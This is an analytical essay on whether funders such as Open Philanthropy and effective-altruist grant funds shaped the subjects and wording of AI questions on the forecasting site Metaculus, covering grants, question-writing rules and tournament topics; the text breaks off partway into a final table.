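# Sponsor influence on which AI questions forecasting platforms ask

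## Metaculus, its funders and the meaning of sponsor influence

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and later receive a score for their accuracy. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015, with an early focus on advances in science and technology. Anyone can register and forecast. Most users compete for reputation, measured by points and a public track record, though some groups of questions carry cash prizes. Forecasters don't stake money on outcomes, unlike traders in prediction markets, who buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens.

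In September 2022 Metaculus (2022) reported that its users had made more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions. In the same post, it announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also binds it to stated public purposes. Its charter commits it to developing the forecasting community and forecasting research, widening public access to forecasts, and supporting "stakeholders who are serving the public good" by informing their decisions. The third purpose is the most relevant to sponsor influence, since the stakeholders whose decisions Metaculus informs may also be paying it.

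### How a question runs

A Metaculus question starts as a draft written by a user, a staff member or an outside partner. The most important part is the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question. If the question is whether any AI system will score above 90% on a certain exam before the end of 2028, the criteria have to specify which version of the exam counts, who may report the score, whether the system may search the internet, and what happens if the examiners withdraw the test. The achievement itself, here a score above 90%, is called the milestone.

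Moderators review the question before it opens. Forecasters enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or spread probability over a range of numbers or dates for one that asks how much or when. They can revise their forecasts as news comes in, until the question closes. The site combines their forecasts into a single forecast, the community prediction. Once the event has happened, or the deadline has passed without it, Metaculus applies the criteria to decide the answer and awards points. It uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe.

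Many questions belong to a tournament, a group of questions that Metaculus scores together, usually with prize money. Outside partners are easiest to see in tournaments. For example, Metaculus ran a COVID-19 tournament called Keep Virginia Safe with the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute and the state's health department.

### Who has paid, and for what

Here, a sponsor is any organization that pays for a forecasting platform, a tournament or a set of questions. It can give a platform grant, which supports running and improving the site and is not tied to specific questions. Or it can pay for commissioned questions, which the platform writes or hosts because the sponsor wanted forecasts on that subject. In practice, the two kinds of funding are often hard to tell apart.

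Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in San Francisco that treats advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe, is by far the largest known sponsor of Metaculus. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The organisation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, lists five awards to Metaculus.

Open Philanthropy's relationship with Metaculus began in July 2019 with a contract for forecasts about the future of machine learning. An outside adviser, Carl Shulman, had recommended the contract, which Open Philanthropy placed within its programme on risks from advanced AI. It also paid $121,124 to Hypermind, a French forecasting company, to collaborate with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. Open Philanthropy named four themes for the tournament: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research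 trends, and economic and financial impact. Although Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophe, in this case it paid for questions about measurable progress, and none of the four themes covered disasters.

The funding that followed was much larger, and most of it came as platform grants. In explaining the 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected better tools for planning in areas "such as mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens", and it listed itself and its grantees first among the expected users. It described the purpose of the 2023 grant in softer terms, as more accurate forecasts in domains relevant to its work, such as AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) repeated that purpose almost word for word, and added that Metaculus sells forecasting services to organisations, including tournaments on topics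 they pick. A funder that gives these reasons is partly a donor and partly a prospective customer, because it wants a good forecasting site to exist and wants that site to be good at the subjects it makes grants in.

The fifth award paid for tournaments that compare forecasts by large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with forecasts by people. Open Philanthropy made the award under a call for projects that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, again within its AI-risk programme.

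Metaculus's smaller funders also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it rank catastrophic risks among the top priorities. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the movement's pooled donation funds, backed Metaculus before Open Philanthropy did. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) records a payment to Aguirre for a "major expansion" of the site and its community. The fund paid again a year later. In its *April 2020* (2020), Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explained that the team that curated Metaculus's questions was "much better at producing forecasts that I care about" than rival platforms, and he guessed that others working on catastrophic risk would agree.

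The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund, was more involved in the choice of questions than any other funder on the list. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) describes two grants. The first, of $234,543, was for staff to run about ten tournaments, on subjects that might include AI, biosecurity, animal welfare, climate change and global poverty. The second, of $73,500, put $20,000 towards prizes and the rest towards a year's salary for an "EA Question Author". The question author's duties would likely include helping to decide which causes and topics should have tournaments, and drafting questions relevant to effective altruism.

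In October 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for a tournament on thirty statistics from the research site Our World in Data, including carbon emissions, nuclear stockpiles and supercomputer performance. The prize pool was $20,000, but Metaculus did not give the size of the grant. FTX went bankrupt within weeks, and Metaculus promised that winners would still receive their prizes.

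AI developers contribute in kind. Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* says that donations from Anthropic and OpenAI cover the cost of the language models entrants use to build forecasting bots. More recently, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended general support for Metaculus from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and has long funded work on AI risk. The fund warned that some of its recommendations might never become grants.

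| Date | Sponsor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $70,000 | Expansion of the platform and its community |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Contract for forecasts on machine learning |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $65,000 | Making the site useful to effective altruist and other organisations |
| 2021 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $308,043 | Staff, tournaments, a question author, prizes |
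| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Platform grant |
| October 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Not published | Our World in Data tournament |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Platform grant |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | Platform grant |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $750,000, recommended | General support |
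| 2025–26 season | Anthropic and OpenAI | Credits, value not published | Model costs of entrants in bot tournaments |

### How dependent the platform has been

Open Philanthropy's five awards total $11,882,400, which is about 91% of all the cash in the table if Tallinn's recommended grant was paid in full. About 5% of that total, $632,400, went to projects whose stated subject was AI. The other $11.25 million came as three platform grants, made about a year apart.

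The 91% is a share of known philanthropy, not of income. Metaculus also works with partners who may pay it, such as the Virginia health department and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and held a tournament with Metaculus on alternative proteins. Private companies don't have to file the public accounts that American charities must, and any payments from these partners are not on the public record. Metaculus had about 25 employees in 2023, so that year's $3 million grant comes to roughly $120,000 per employee. If Metaculus spent the grant within a year, it could have covered a large part of the payroll. It seems that in 2022–24 Metaculus depended on one funder to operate at the size it did, and that anyone running it would have known this.

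The smaller sponsors reduce that dependence less than their number suggests. Daniel and colleagues disclosed that the Infrastructure Fund had itself just received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn's 2025 round also supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and METR, which tests what AI models can do. All three work on dangers from AI. A platform that lost Open Philanthropy's money and replaced it with money from these sponsors would still depend on funders with much the same concerns.

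No further platform grant is known after April 2024. Open Philanthropy's list still showed five awards in November 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, recorded $10.08 million for the Forecasting Research Institute in February 2025 and nothing new for Metaculus in *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"*. The Tallinn money would be about a quarter of the last platform grant. Client income or savings may have filled the gap, or the platform may have shrunk, but the grant lists don't show which.

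Then the programme behind most of this money closed. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving had an open call for work on AI forecasting and sound reasoning, with $8–10 million planned. An update to its *Request for Proposals* told applicants that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, though Coefficient Giving says that it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, naming Navigating Transformative AI. This change could affect the choice of questions more than the loss of money. A forecasting programme can support a platform because good forecasts are useful in general, but a fund for AI risk would have to justify a grant by what the platform does for AI risk. If Metaculus applies there, its AI questions will be the main thing it has to offer.

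### The founder, and the problem of who chose whom

Concern with AI risk could have reached Metaculus through its co-founder Anthony Aguirre as well as through its sponsors. The Future of Life Institute's staff biography, *Anthony Aguirre*, describes him as the institute's president and chief executive and "a creator" of Metaculus. The institute's *Our people* still listed him in that post in June 2026. The institute campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. AXRP's *38.7* (2025), a podcast interview with Aguirre, introduces it as one of the oldest and most prominent organisations concerned with AI and human survival, and mentions the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. An undated profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Anthony Aguirre*, also describes him as president of Metaculus, though Deger Turan runs the company as chief executive. None of the money in the table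 came from the institute, so its link to Metaculus is through personnel.

In 2020, two years before the first multi-million grant, Habryka was already praising the question team's choices and giving them as a reason to fund Metaculus. Funders with an interest in AI risk may have picked the platform because it already asked the questions they wanted answered. This complicates any account in which a neutral platform turned towards AI after taking a funder's money.

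The timing of events in 2022 suggests that funding may have influenced Metaculus's focus on AI, but it is weak evidence. Open Philanthropy made its $5.5 million grant in May. In September, Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive, named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as the platform's four main areas, and announced a dedicated AI forecasting team with three positions to fill immediately. She gave as the reason that AI promises "both enormous risks and opportunities", and did not mention the grant. The grant may have paid for a team that Metaculus had long wanted, it may be why the AI team came ahead of a climate team, or both.

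### Four things a sponsor might influence

A sponsor might influence a question's subject, its wording, the effort forecasters put into it, or how it is resolved and scored. These differ a good deal in how easily money could affect them and how visible the effect would be.

A question's subject is the easiest part for a sponsor to influence. A sponsor who pays for a tournament on AI hardware causes questions on AI hardware to be written. The clearest case on record is the Infrastructure Fund's question author, whose job description included helping to choose the topics. Platform grants influence subjects less directly, if at all. No published grant notice names a question that Metaculus had to ask. But the funder said which domains it cared about and decided each year whether to renew, so staff who wanted a renewal had a reason to be strong in those domains without being asked. This is an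 inference from incentives, and no public document shows it happening.

Wording covers the choice of milestone and everything in the resolution criteria. Two questions on the same subject can leave readers with different impressions if, for example, one asks when an AI system will pass a demanding exam and the other asks when a tenth of small firms will pay for such a system. A sponsor who drafts or comments on questions can affect their wording. The question author's duties included drafting questions. Nothing published about the Open Philanthropy grants shows that the funder edited a question on the site.

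Prize money buys effort. In the FTX-funded tournament, Metaculus paid professional forecasters to work alongside the public, and Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* offered prizes for accuracy on outcomes one and three years away, but for insightful comments on those ten to a hundred years away. The sponsor's money therefore drew a different kind of work to the distant questions. The donations from Anthropic and OpenAI make it cheaper to build a bot and may affect which models people build with. They have little effect on what the bots must predict, because Metaculus imports most questions in its main bot tournament from the site's ordinary feed and generates those in a smaller contest automatically from public data.

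Resolution and scoring are the hardest parts for a sponsor to influence. A sponsor who wanted a false "yes" would need Metaculus to misapply public criteria in front of forecasters who would lose points and have good reason to object. The published grant notices give no sponsor a say in how questions resolve. But whoever writes the criteria decides in advance what counts as a yes, and that choice affects the score even if the question is resolved honestly.

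The dispute over Metaculus and its funders is mainly about which subjects the questions cover, and almost as much about how they are worded. The charge is agenda-setting, which means influencing what people pay attention to rather than what they conclude about it. On this view, a reader of the site finds many careful forecasts about the arrival of powerful AI and fewer about its duller effects, and takes the proportions as a guide to what matters. The usual defence is that Metaculus scores sponsored questions by the same rules as all others. This can be true without answering the charge, because it only concerns how questions are resolved and scored. Likewise, proof that sponsors shaped the list of questions would not show that any forecast on it was biased.

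Funders' published conflict-of-interest rules do not cover this dispute either. They protect the donor's money from favouritism but do not address whether the donor's interests then shape the list of questions. Open Philanthropy bars its outside advisers from recommending money for organisations they belong to. Michael Aird, who assessed the Infrastructure Fund grants, stood aside from the vote because he was working with Metaculus on a tournament of his own.

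## How a sponsor's interest becomes a published question

Every question on Metaculus requires people to propose a subject, draft the text, approve it for publication, and later decide the answer. How many of these steps a sponsor can influence depends on how its money reaches the platform. Metaculus has published a good deal about drafting and resolution, but almost nothing about who approves the questions that clients pay for. In the table, "probably" marks cells based on inference.

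| Route | Who proposes | Who drafts | Who approves | Who resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User submission | Any user | The same user | Elected volunteer moderators | Metaculus administrators |
| Paid commission (2019) | Open Philanthropy and Metaculus, in unknown shares | Probably Metaculus | Not public | Probably Metaculus administrators |
| Partner tournament | The partner, by stating its goals | Metaculus | Not public | Metaculus administrators |
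| Platform grant | The funder names domains but no questions | Users and staff, as usual | As usual | Metaculus administrators |
| Staff-written question | Metaculus staff | Metaculus staff | Probably Metaculus staff | Metaculus administrators |

### User submissions and the rules for writing questions

The best-documented route involves no sponsor. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, any user can draft and submit a question. Elected volunteers called Community Moderators then accept it, ask for changes or reject it, usually within a week or two. The text can change until the question opens. After that, Metaculus strongly discourages edits because people may already have forecast on the old wording. Anyone who wants to influence the wording therefore needs to do so before most forecasters have seen the question.

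Metaculus requires authors to write in a neutral tone, with Wikipedia as the model. They must also explain why the question matters in a background passage of at least 100 words, and Metaculus suggests quoting predictions by public figures or institutions to do this. A passage can quote three researchers who expect an AI catastrophe and still be neutral in tone. The tone rule applies to each question separately, so a site could follow it while publishing forty even-handed questions about AI catastrophe and two about AI in clerical work.

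The guidelines devote the most space to resolution criteria. Question writers should define their terms, name an authoritative source, plan for that source to stop publishing, and consider borderline cases. Metaculus also asks them to apply the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who can see the future could say definitely whether its criteria had been met. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that has trouble passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Metaculus thinks the answer would be great to know, but asks how anyone would tell one type of AI goal from another. It advises replacing such a question with several narrow ones.

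Metaculus's demand for clear criteria is an obstacle for a sponsor worried about AI catastrophe, because the things the sponsor most wants to know are hard to define. Chip prices and exam scores are easy to define, so this demand may do as much as any sponsor to push the platform's AI questions towards quantities that are already tracked.

The notability rule excludes much less. Metaculus requires a public question to interest at least some users besides its author, and suggests making other questions private. Almost any topic proposed by a sponsor, or by a critic of that sponsor, would pass.

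Metaculus also has priorities of its own. It accepts questions on nearly anything that meets its rules, but it lists seven primary focus areas: science, technology, effective altruism, artificial intelligence, health, geopolitics and far-future forecasting (ten years or more ahead). Effective altruism is the only one that is a movement rather than a subject, and most of Metaculus's known philanthropic money has come from that movement. But the list is undated, and the founders' interest in distant futures would explain part of it without any grant.

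Metaculus also rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, "unless we judge the question to be important enough". It does not define importance or say who judges it. Suppose one user asks whether AI has replaced a tenth of the paralegals in Ohio, and another asks whether any AI company has concealed a serious loss of control over a model. Answering either question would take a small research project, so both exceed the limit and would be published only if staff thought them important enough. Nothing on record suggests that a sponsor has ever bought an exception. But an administrator who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe would presumably be more willing to make one for the second question, and a client whose fee covers staff time has less need of one.

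Under Metaculus's guidelines, only administrators can resolve a question, and no question may give that power to its author or to anyone else in the community. This rule would stop a sponsor from judging the answer to its own question.

Practice seems to have been looser on the early AI questions. In January 2019, half a year before Open Philanthropy's contract, Metaculus already had a separate AI site. In *The AI Fermi Prize*, Jacob Lagerros (jacobklagerros, 2019) offered $400 and $200 every two weeks for the best comments there. The "Metaculus AI team" picked the winners at its sole discretion, and the contacts were Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, both at private email addresses. Their company, Parallel, also recruited members for a council to settle AI questions. Members would sign a public pledge, attend a meeting and vote, without having to give reasons. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative,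 a charity concerned with threats to human survival, supported the council with a grant, so a funder with a stake in the subject was paying for resolution itself. It is unclear whether the council ever voted on anything.

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes a similar, later case. Someone who had written many of the unresolved AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones on the AI site within weeks, but this had not happened eighteen months later. The question writer apparently expected to resolve the questions too. The guidelines now forbid this, though that rule may be newer than the arrangement.

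### The 2019 commission

Open Philanthropy's first payment to Metaculus is the clearest case of a sponsor buying AI questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023), a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, wrote that the organization had "commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress". The set had 111 questions, which also ran on Hypermind.

The approval on record concerns the funding. Open Philanthropy says its decision-makers discuss in detail the reasoning behind recommendations from outside advisers such as Carl Shulman. In its notice, it does not say who would draft or approve the questions, and neither organisation appears to have published that information since.

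The subjects are easier to trace. In its notice of the parallel Hypermind contract, Open Philanthropy named four themes, and Prieto sorted the finished questions into four categories that match them one for one. Hardware and supercomputing became questions on computing power, and performance and benchmarks became questions on test scores. Research trends became counts of new papers, and economic and financial impact became questions on subjects such as the market value of technology companies. This match is the best evidence that a plan on file with the sponsor determined what forecasters saw, but it doesn't show whose plan it was. Metaculus may have proposed the themes and Open Philanthropy may only have written them down.

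A third group, the tournament's advisory board, may have influenced the drafts. The tournament's page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, lists six board members. Three worked at OpenAI, including Max Wainwright, the Metaculus co-founder. The others came from the AI Foundation, Stanford's AI Index and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied risks to human survival. None came from Open Philanthropy. Metaculus does not describe what the board did. If its members commented on drafts, employees of an AI developer may have examined the wording more closely than the sponsor did.

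Prieto's assessment suggests that Open Philanthropy did not vet each question. He could not see how some of them bore on AI progress. Several were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, but as far as he could tell those machines mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. Others were about how many papers would appear in a research field over about six months, which may depend mostly on conference deadlines. A sponsor who had reviewed the drafts carefully would probably have raised these doubts before paying for forecasts. But someone may have raised them and been overruled, or Prieto, who was giving his own views, may have had stricter standards than the people who set up the contract.

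The commission also led to questions about the distant future that the contest could not score. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), published when the tournament began, explained that each round contained questions that would resolve only after the prizes had been awarded and so would not affect rankings. Metaculus nevertheless told entrants that these "might be the most important to answer", and required them to answer every question to win a prize. It gave its own reasons for this, including a wish to measure how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. The announcement doesn't mention Open Philanthropy, so an entrant who relied on it would not have learned who was paying.

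### Partner tournaments

Metaculus now has a standard process for clients, described on its page for prospective partners. The client explains its goals, Metaculus breaks the problem down into questions, and the tournament opens, so the client chooses the subject and Metaculus writes the questions. In 2025, Metaculus ran a contest for the hedge fund Bridgewater with 46 questions on topics of strategic interest to the firm. Bridgewater uses the contest to recruit, so it has reason to care about the topics but little reason to care what the forecasts are.

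Metaculus invites organisations to put "the questions that you care about most" to its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their accuracy, either in private or on the public site. In 2026 it was also offering custom tests of language models and forecasting bots, for which it would write and resolve the questions and score the answers. Metaculus does not mention its volunteer moderators when describing these services, so staff presumably approve paid questions themselves. A paying client would normally expect to see drafts and object to bad ones. Metaculus has not said whether clients do, or what happens if a client insists on a wording that staff dislike.

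A tournament's partner and its funder can be different organizations. In the Our World in Data tournament of 2022, the FTX Future Fund supplied the money, and Metaculus worked in "close collaboration" with the Our World in Data team, whose statistics determined what the questions could be about. Some partners may pay nothing. In March 2024, *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series With Timothy B. Lee* (christian, 2024) announced a set of AI questions drawn from a technology journalist's newsletter and mentioned no fee. Metaculus also sometimes looks for funders itself. Its *Forecasting for a complex world* invites non-profits in its core focus areas to get in touch about "collaborating on a grant". In that arrangement, the platform and the non-profit write the proposal, and the sponsor mainly decides whether to fund it.

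Readers can identify some sponsor involvement from labels. According to Metaculus' *Our new partnership system*, questions that Metaculus develops with an outside organisation are posted through a dedicated account and carry that organisation's name. A partner that wants to stay unnamed gets two Greek letters as a pseudonym. Metaculus defends this by saying that it respects partners' privacy just as it respects forecasters' privacy. The comparison is weak because an anonymous forecaster contributes only one of many forecasts to the community prediction, while an anonymous partner may have chosen the question that everyone else is forecasting. Readers can still tell from the label that an outside organisation was involved, even when they can't work out its motives.

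Metaculus's rule requires a tag for a small commission but not for a platform grant fifty times larger, because no particular question comes out of a grant. Such a grant still pays the people who write the site's questions.

### Platform grants, staff questions and anticipation

After a platform grant, users still submit questions and moderators still review them, but the grant changes who works for the platform. Metaculus advertised for an AI Forecasting Lead to develop "a comprehensive AI forecasting agenda". It told applicants to its AI team that the work would include writing questions, running tournaments and sharing insights with "key decision makers". Formally, then, employees set the AI agenda, and Open Philanthropy, the sponsor, had no part in it.

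They knew who was paying. The new chief technology officer, who signed as Dan, told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that it was a fantastic time to join, and the first reason he gave was that "we're well funded by Open Philanthropy".

Staff in that position can serve a funder's interests without instructions, by choosing subjects they expect it to value. Two facts about Open Philanthropy make this more plausible. Its AI governance team was responsible for forecasting grants until the organisation set up a separate forecasting programme (Tereick 2024, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*), so Metaculus was dealing with AI policy staff when it sought its first two platform grants. Tereick, who led the new programme, also confirmed that past grants had been made partly to inform Open Philanthropy's own decisions.

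The documents do not show anyone choosing a question to please the funder. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because an employee who had always worried about AI would sincerely make the same choices. The strongest evidence would be staff following a change in the funder's priorities that they did not agree with, but no public record shows this happening.

There is one public example of a question that began with the funder's staff. Prieto, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, published his analysis of the AI tournament on 27 July 2023, three months after Open Philanthropy's second platform grant. He had found that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Peter Mühlbacher, a Metaculus employee, had a friendly discussion of the result with him in the comments. Twelve days after the analysis appeared, Mühlbacher announced a new Metaculus question on whether the underestimation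 would continue, and thanked Prieto for "inspiring this question". Nobody paid for the question, the exchange was public, and the question concerned Metaculus's own accuracy, so it's hard to see anything improper in it.

Open Philanthropy's 2024 award for contests between language models and people falls between a platform grant and a commission. Open Philanthropy chose the kind of project, Metaculus proposed the tournaments, and the grant notice, *Metaculus forecasting tournaments*, lists no questions.

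### Lists that outsiders write for a funder

A sponsor can also shape questions before any platform is involved, by paying someone to work out what is worth asking. For example, Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of questions, to get more accurate models of AI progress. Each question has one to three stars for importance, and those with three stars also have a tag for the best way to answer them, such as a forecasting tournament, a longer research project or a rough calculation.

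The headings include safety and alignment, warning signs, militarisation and the effects of deliberately slowing AI down. One section covers the harm that effective altruists and others worried about AI might do by getting things wrong, so the writers were willing to criticise the sponsor's circle. But the list closely follows the sponsor's way of thinking. Fourteen entries are about what values to give the parameters of a model by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who estimated when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI. The list includes a question about three-dimensional chips because her predictions depend on such techniques.

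Sometimes a question's stated purpose has little to do with its apparent subject. One entry asks when fully self-driving cars will go on sale. The writers included it as a test case, reasoning that people who can't build a car that drives as well as a human probably can't build "a world-destroying agent" either. If a platform published the question without that note, readers would think it was about transport. A sponsor's concern with catastrophe can therefore shape a list of questions that hardly mention catastrophe, and anyone who measures influence by counting alarming titles will miss it.

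Requiring clear resolution criteria can keep highly rated questions out of tournaments. Among the top-rated questions that the writers tagged as fit for a tournament are the amount of computation in the largest training run and the performance per dollar of Nvidia's best chip. They also rated highly a question on how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from training a model ten or more times larger than GPT-4, but tagged it as unresolvable, or too difficult to resolve. They suggested that Open Philanthropy might commission a private group of forecasters to answer such questions.

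They also gave advice on platforms. They thought Metaculus's earlier AI tournament had seen only "bounded success" and, if limited to one platform, they would try Manifold, a rival site where users create their own prediction markets. Manifold is less strict about wording, so it would also accept more of the questions. A sponsor that finds Metaculus's rules too strict can therefore take its questions to another platform. The list was a recommendation, and Open Philanthropy may or may not have acted on it.

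### Complaints that the questions were of little use

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part in the AI tournament, thinks the questions sponsors paid for mostly didn't help them make decisions, which would be surprising if sponsors had closely controlled those questions. Commenting on Tereick's announcement in March 2024, he wrote that the tournament had attracted few forecasters and was not much fun. He guessed that it had "significantly improved ~no important decisions". He found the platforms that Open Philanthropy had funded generally underwhelming for the money, though he allowed that they might have had some influence in private. A few days later he said that he had probably overstated parts of this.

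Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, replied that forecasts are like accounting: they rarely lead to one big decision but keep an organisation on course. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy kept paying for predictions that were "very much for their questions". He took this as a sign that it found them useful, though he admitted he knew little about its inner workings. If he was right, at least some of the funder's money bought answers to its own questions.

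In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists had spent heavily on forecasting and got little of use from it. The Forecasting Research Institute answered in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that it had completed commissioned research that directly informed grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. This supports commissions, though the institute does research for clients rather than running an open platform where users submit questions.

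Metaculus has a better counterexample in public health. In *christian's Shortform*, christian reported that the Virginia Department of Health had used forecasts from one tournament in its planning sessions and shared them with state epidemiologists and the governor's office. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, had sponsored the tournament. The health department had plans to make and could say what it needed to know. Open Philanthropy's AI grantmakers were trying to understand a technology whose most important effects might be decades off, and that aim is much harder to turn into a question with a date and a source.

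Lifland blamed the disappointing results partly on the difficulty of writing good questions. He wanted questions on which people working on AI safety disagree and which would resolve soon enough to show who was right, and he found it "kind of wild" how little success anyone had had in writing them. The disappointing results therefore don't prove that the sponsor had no control. Open Philanthropy may have received the themes it wanted, then learned little about the dangers it had in mind from questions with clear answers. A lack of useful answers isn't evidence against agenda-setting either, since forecasters spent their time on 111 questions about AI progress because a sponsor had paid for them, whether or not anyone at Open Philanthropy changed a grant as a result.

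## What sponsored and unsponsored AI questions ask about

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019 through its AI-risk programme, and catastrophe is not among their subjects. If its funding led to alarming questions anywhere, we would expect to find them in this set.

### The 111 commissioned questions

The questions fall into four categories: economic indicators, paper counts, computing hardware and benchmark scores. Prieto's examples include an economic question about the weight of information technology in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and a hardware question about how much calculation the best graphics chip delivers per dollar. Every question about papers asked how many in some branch of machine learning would appear online before a given date. Deadlines ran from six months to more than six years.

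These questions would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to buy shares in a chip maker than to someone worried about extinction. So the simplest version of the charge, that a funder worried about AI risk paid for questions about that risk, is wrong about the one set where it should be easiest to prove.

Sponsors may still have influenced the choice of subjects in a subtler way. People use trends in chips and test scores to estimate when powerful AI will arrive, and Open Philanthropy's AI staff wanted to know that date because they feared what might follow. But the same questions would also suit an analyst at a bank, so the list of subjects doesn't show which reader they were written for.

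The set also covers economic and social issues narrowly. "Economic and financial impact", one of the themes in Open Philanthropy's contract notice, could have included wages, layoffs, or whether firms made money from the AI tools they bought, but Prieto's examples measure what investors think technology companies are worth. None of the categories obviously fits discrimination, surveillance, working conditions or who controls the most powerful systems. I would guess convenience explains much of this, since stock exchanges publish market values every day and Metaculus prefers questions that take minutes to resolve.

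Even the number of questions in the set is uncertain. Prieto counts 111, while Metaculus lists 90 on the tournament's page, which fits its plan of about thirty in each of three rounds. But Metaculus also lists 51 for the first round alone. The totals may differ because some include discussion threads or questions that resolve too late to count towards prizes. Any shares calculated from the set will depend on which list is used.

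### The earlier AI site

In late 2019 and early 2020, before the tournament opened, Metaculus ran a series of AI questions for a smaller audience, only on its separate AI site. By mid-2023, 34 of those questions had resolved, 23 of them yes-or-no and 11 numerical. Prieto describes the forecasters as a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts.

The agendas in Metaculus' *Weekly forecasting sessions* (2019) come from a few months before that series, so they show what the site's organisers cared about rather than what its later questions covered. Several of the seven topics were technical, such as the cost of training a program to superhuman play in the video game StarCraft. One group discussed the policy implications of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In other sessions, members tried to forecast how much research progress the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would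 make that year, and discussed whether OpenAI LP, OpenAI's new for-profit company, would use its extra computing power for safety work. They also discussed what AI victories in video games implied about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, would arrive.

These questions cover things that people who work on AI safety would want to know, and they are closer to Open Philanthropy's worries than paper counts are. But they are not an unsponsored control group. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) records $27,000 for Jacob Lagerros, one of the site's organisers, to build a private platform giving AI safety and policy researchers direct access to excellent forecasters. He had already received a half-time salary from EA Grants, an effective altruist grant scheme, and project expenses from the Berkeley Existential Risk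 Initiative.

These grants were much smaller than Open Philanthropy's contract, but the agendas they helped support were more openly about safety. This is probably because the organisers wanted the answers themselves or knew the people who did. If so, how close the question writer is to the AI safety community may matter more than the size of the payment.

### AI among the other tournaments

Some money given for AI reasons has paid for questions about other topics. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2024 award funded contests in which bots forecast all sorts of events. Those contests are now part of FutureEval, a project whose domains Metaculus (2026) lists as science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI. Adding up grants by programme would therefore overstate how much of the resulting forecasting is about AI.

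The tournament list gives a rough count for the whole site. In late 2024, a few months after the last of Open Philanthropy's three platform grants, Metaculus' *Tournaments* listed 23 tournaments and question series containing 505 questions. The table sorts them by title.

| Subject, judged by title | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and politics | 61 | 12% |
| Respiratory illness | 50 | 10% |
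| Climate tipping points | 44 | 9% |
| Biosecurity | 38 | 8% |
| Space | 38 | 8% |
| AI | 34 | 7% |
| Bot tournament, many subjects | 33 | 7% |
| Mixed and other | 207 | 41% |

The AI row consists of 27 questions on Chinese AI chips and seven in a series called Situational Awareness, presumably named after Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays about superintelligence. The mixed sets, such as a general prediction contest with 41 questions, must contain a few more AI questions. Some questions may appear in two sets. The list also omits questions that belong to no tournament or series, and Metaculus's ordinary question feed is large.

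Given those limits, AI's 7% share of the list suggests that Open Philanthropy, the site's main funder, had not turned it into an AI-risk project. Adding biosecurity, another of Open Philanthropy's priorities, brings the total to 14%. Elections and flu seasons made up more of the list than AI did.

The choice of partners for AI sets looks more lopsided than the overall total. EA Forum's *Metaculus* shows that the chips tournament supported research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and that the Future of AI series used research questions from the consultancy Arb Research. But the set that christian announced with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee came from outside the AI-risk world. I know of no Metaculus set built with a trade union or a civil rights group, though their absence from the few partnerships named here proves little.

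### Questions that no sponsor is known to have ordered

Metaculus's best-known AI questions came from individual accounts, and their dates matter.

| Date | Question or payment |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Question on AI as the cause of a global catastrophe |
| January 2019 | Follow-up on whether an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone |
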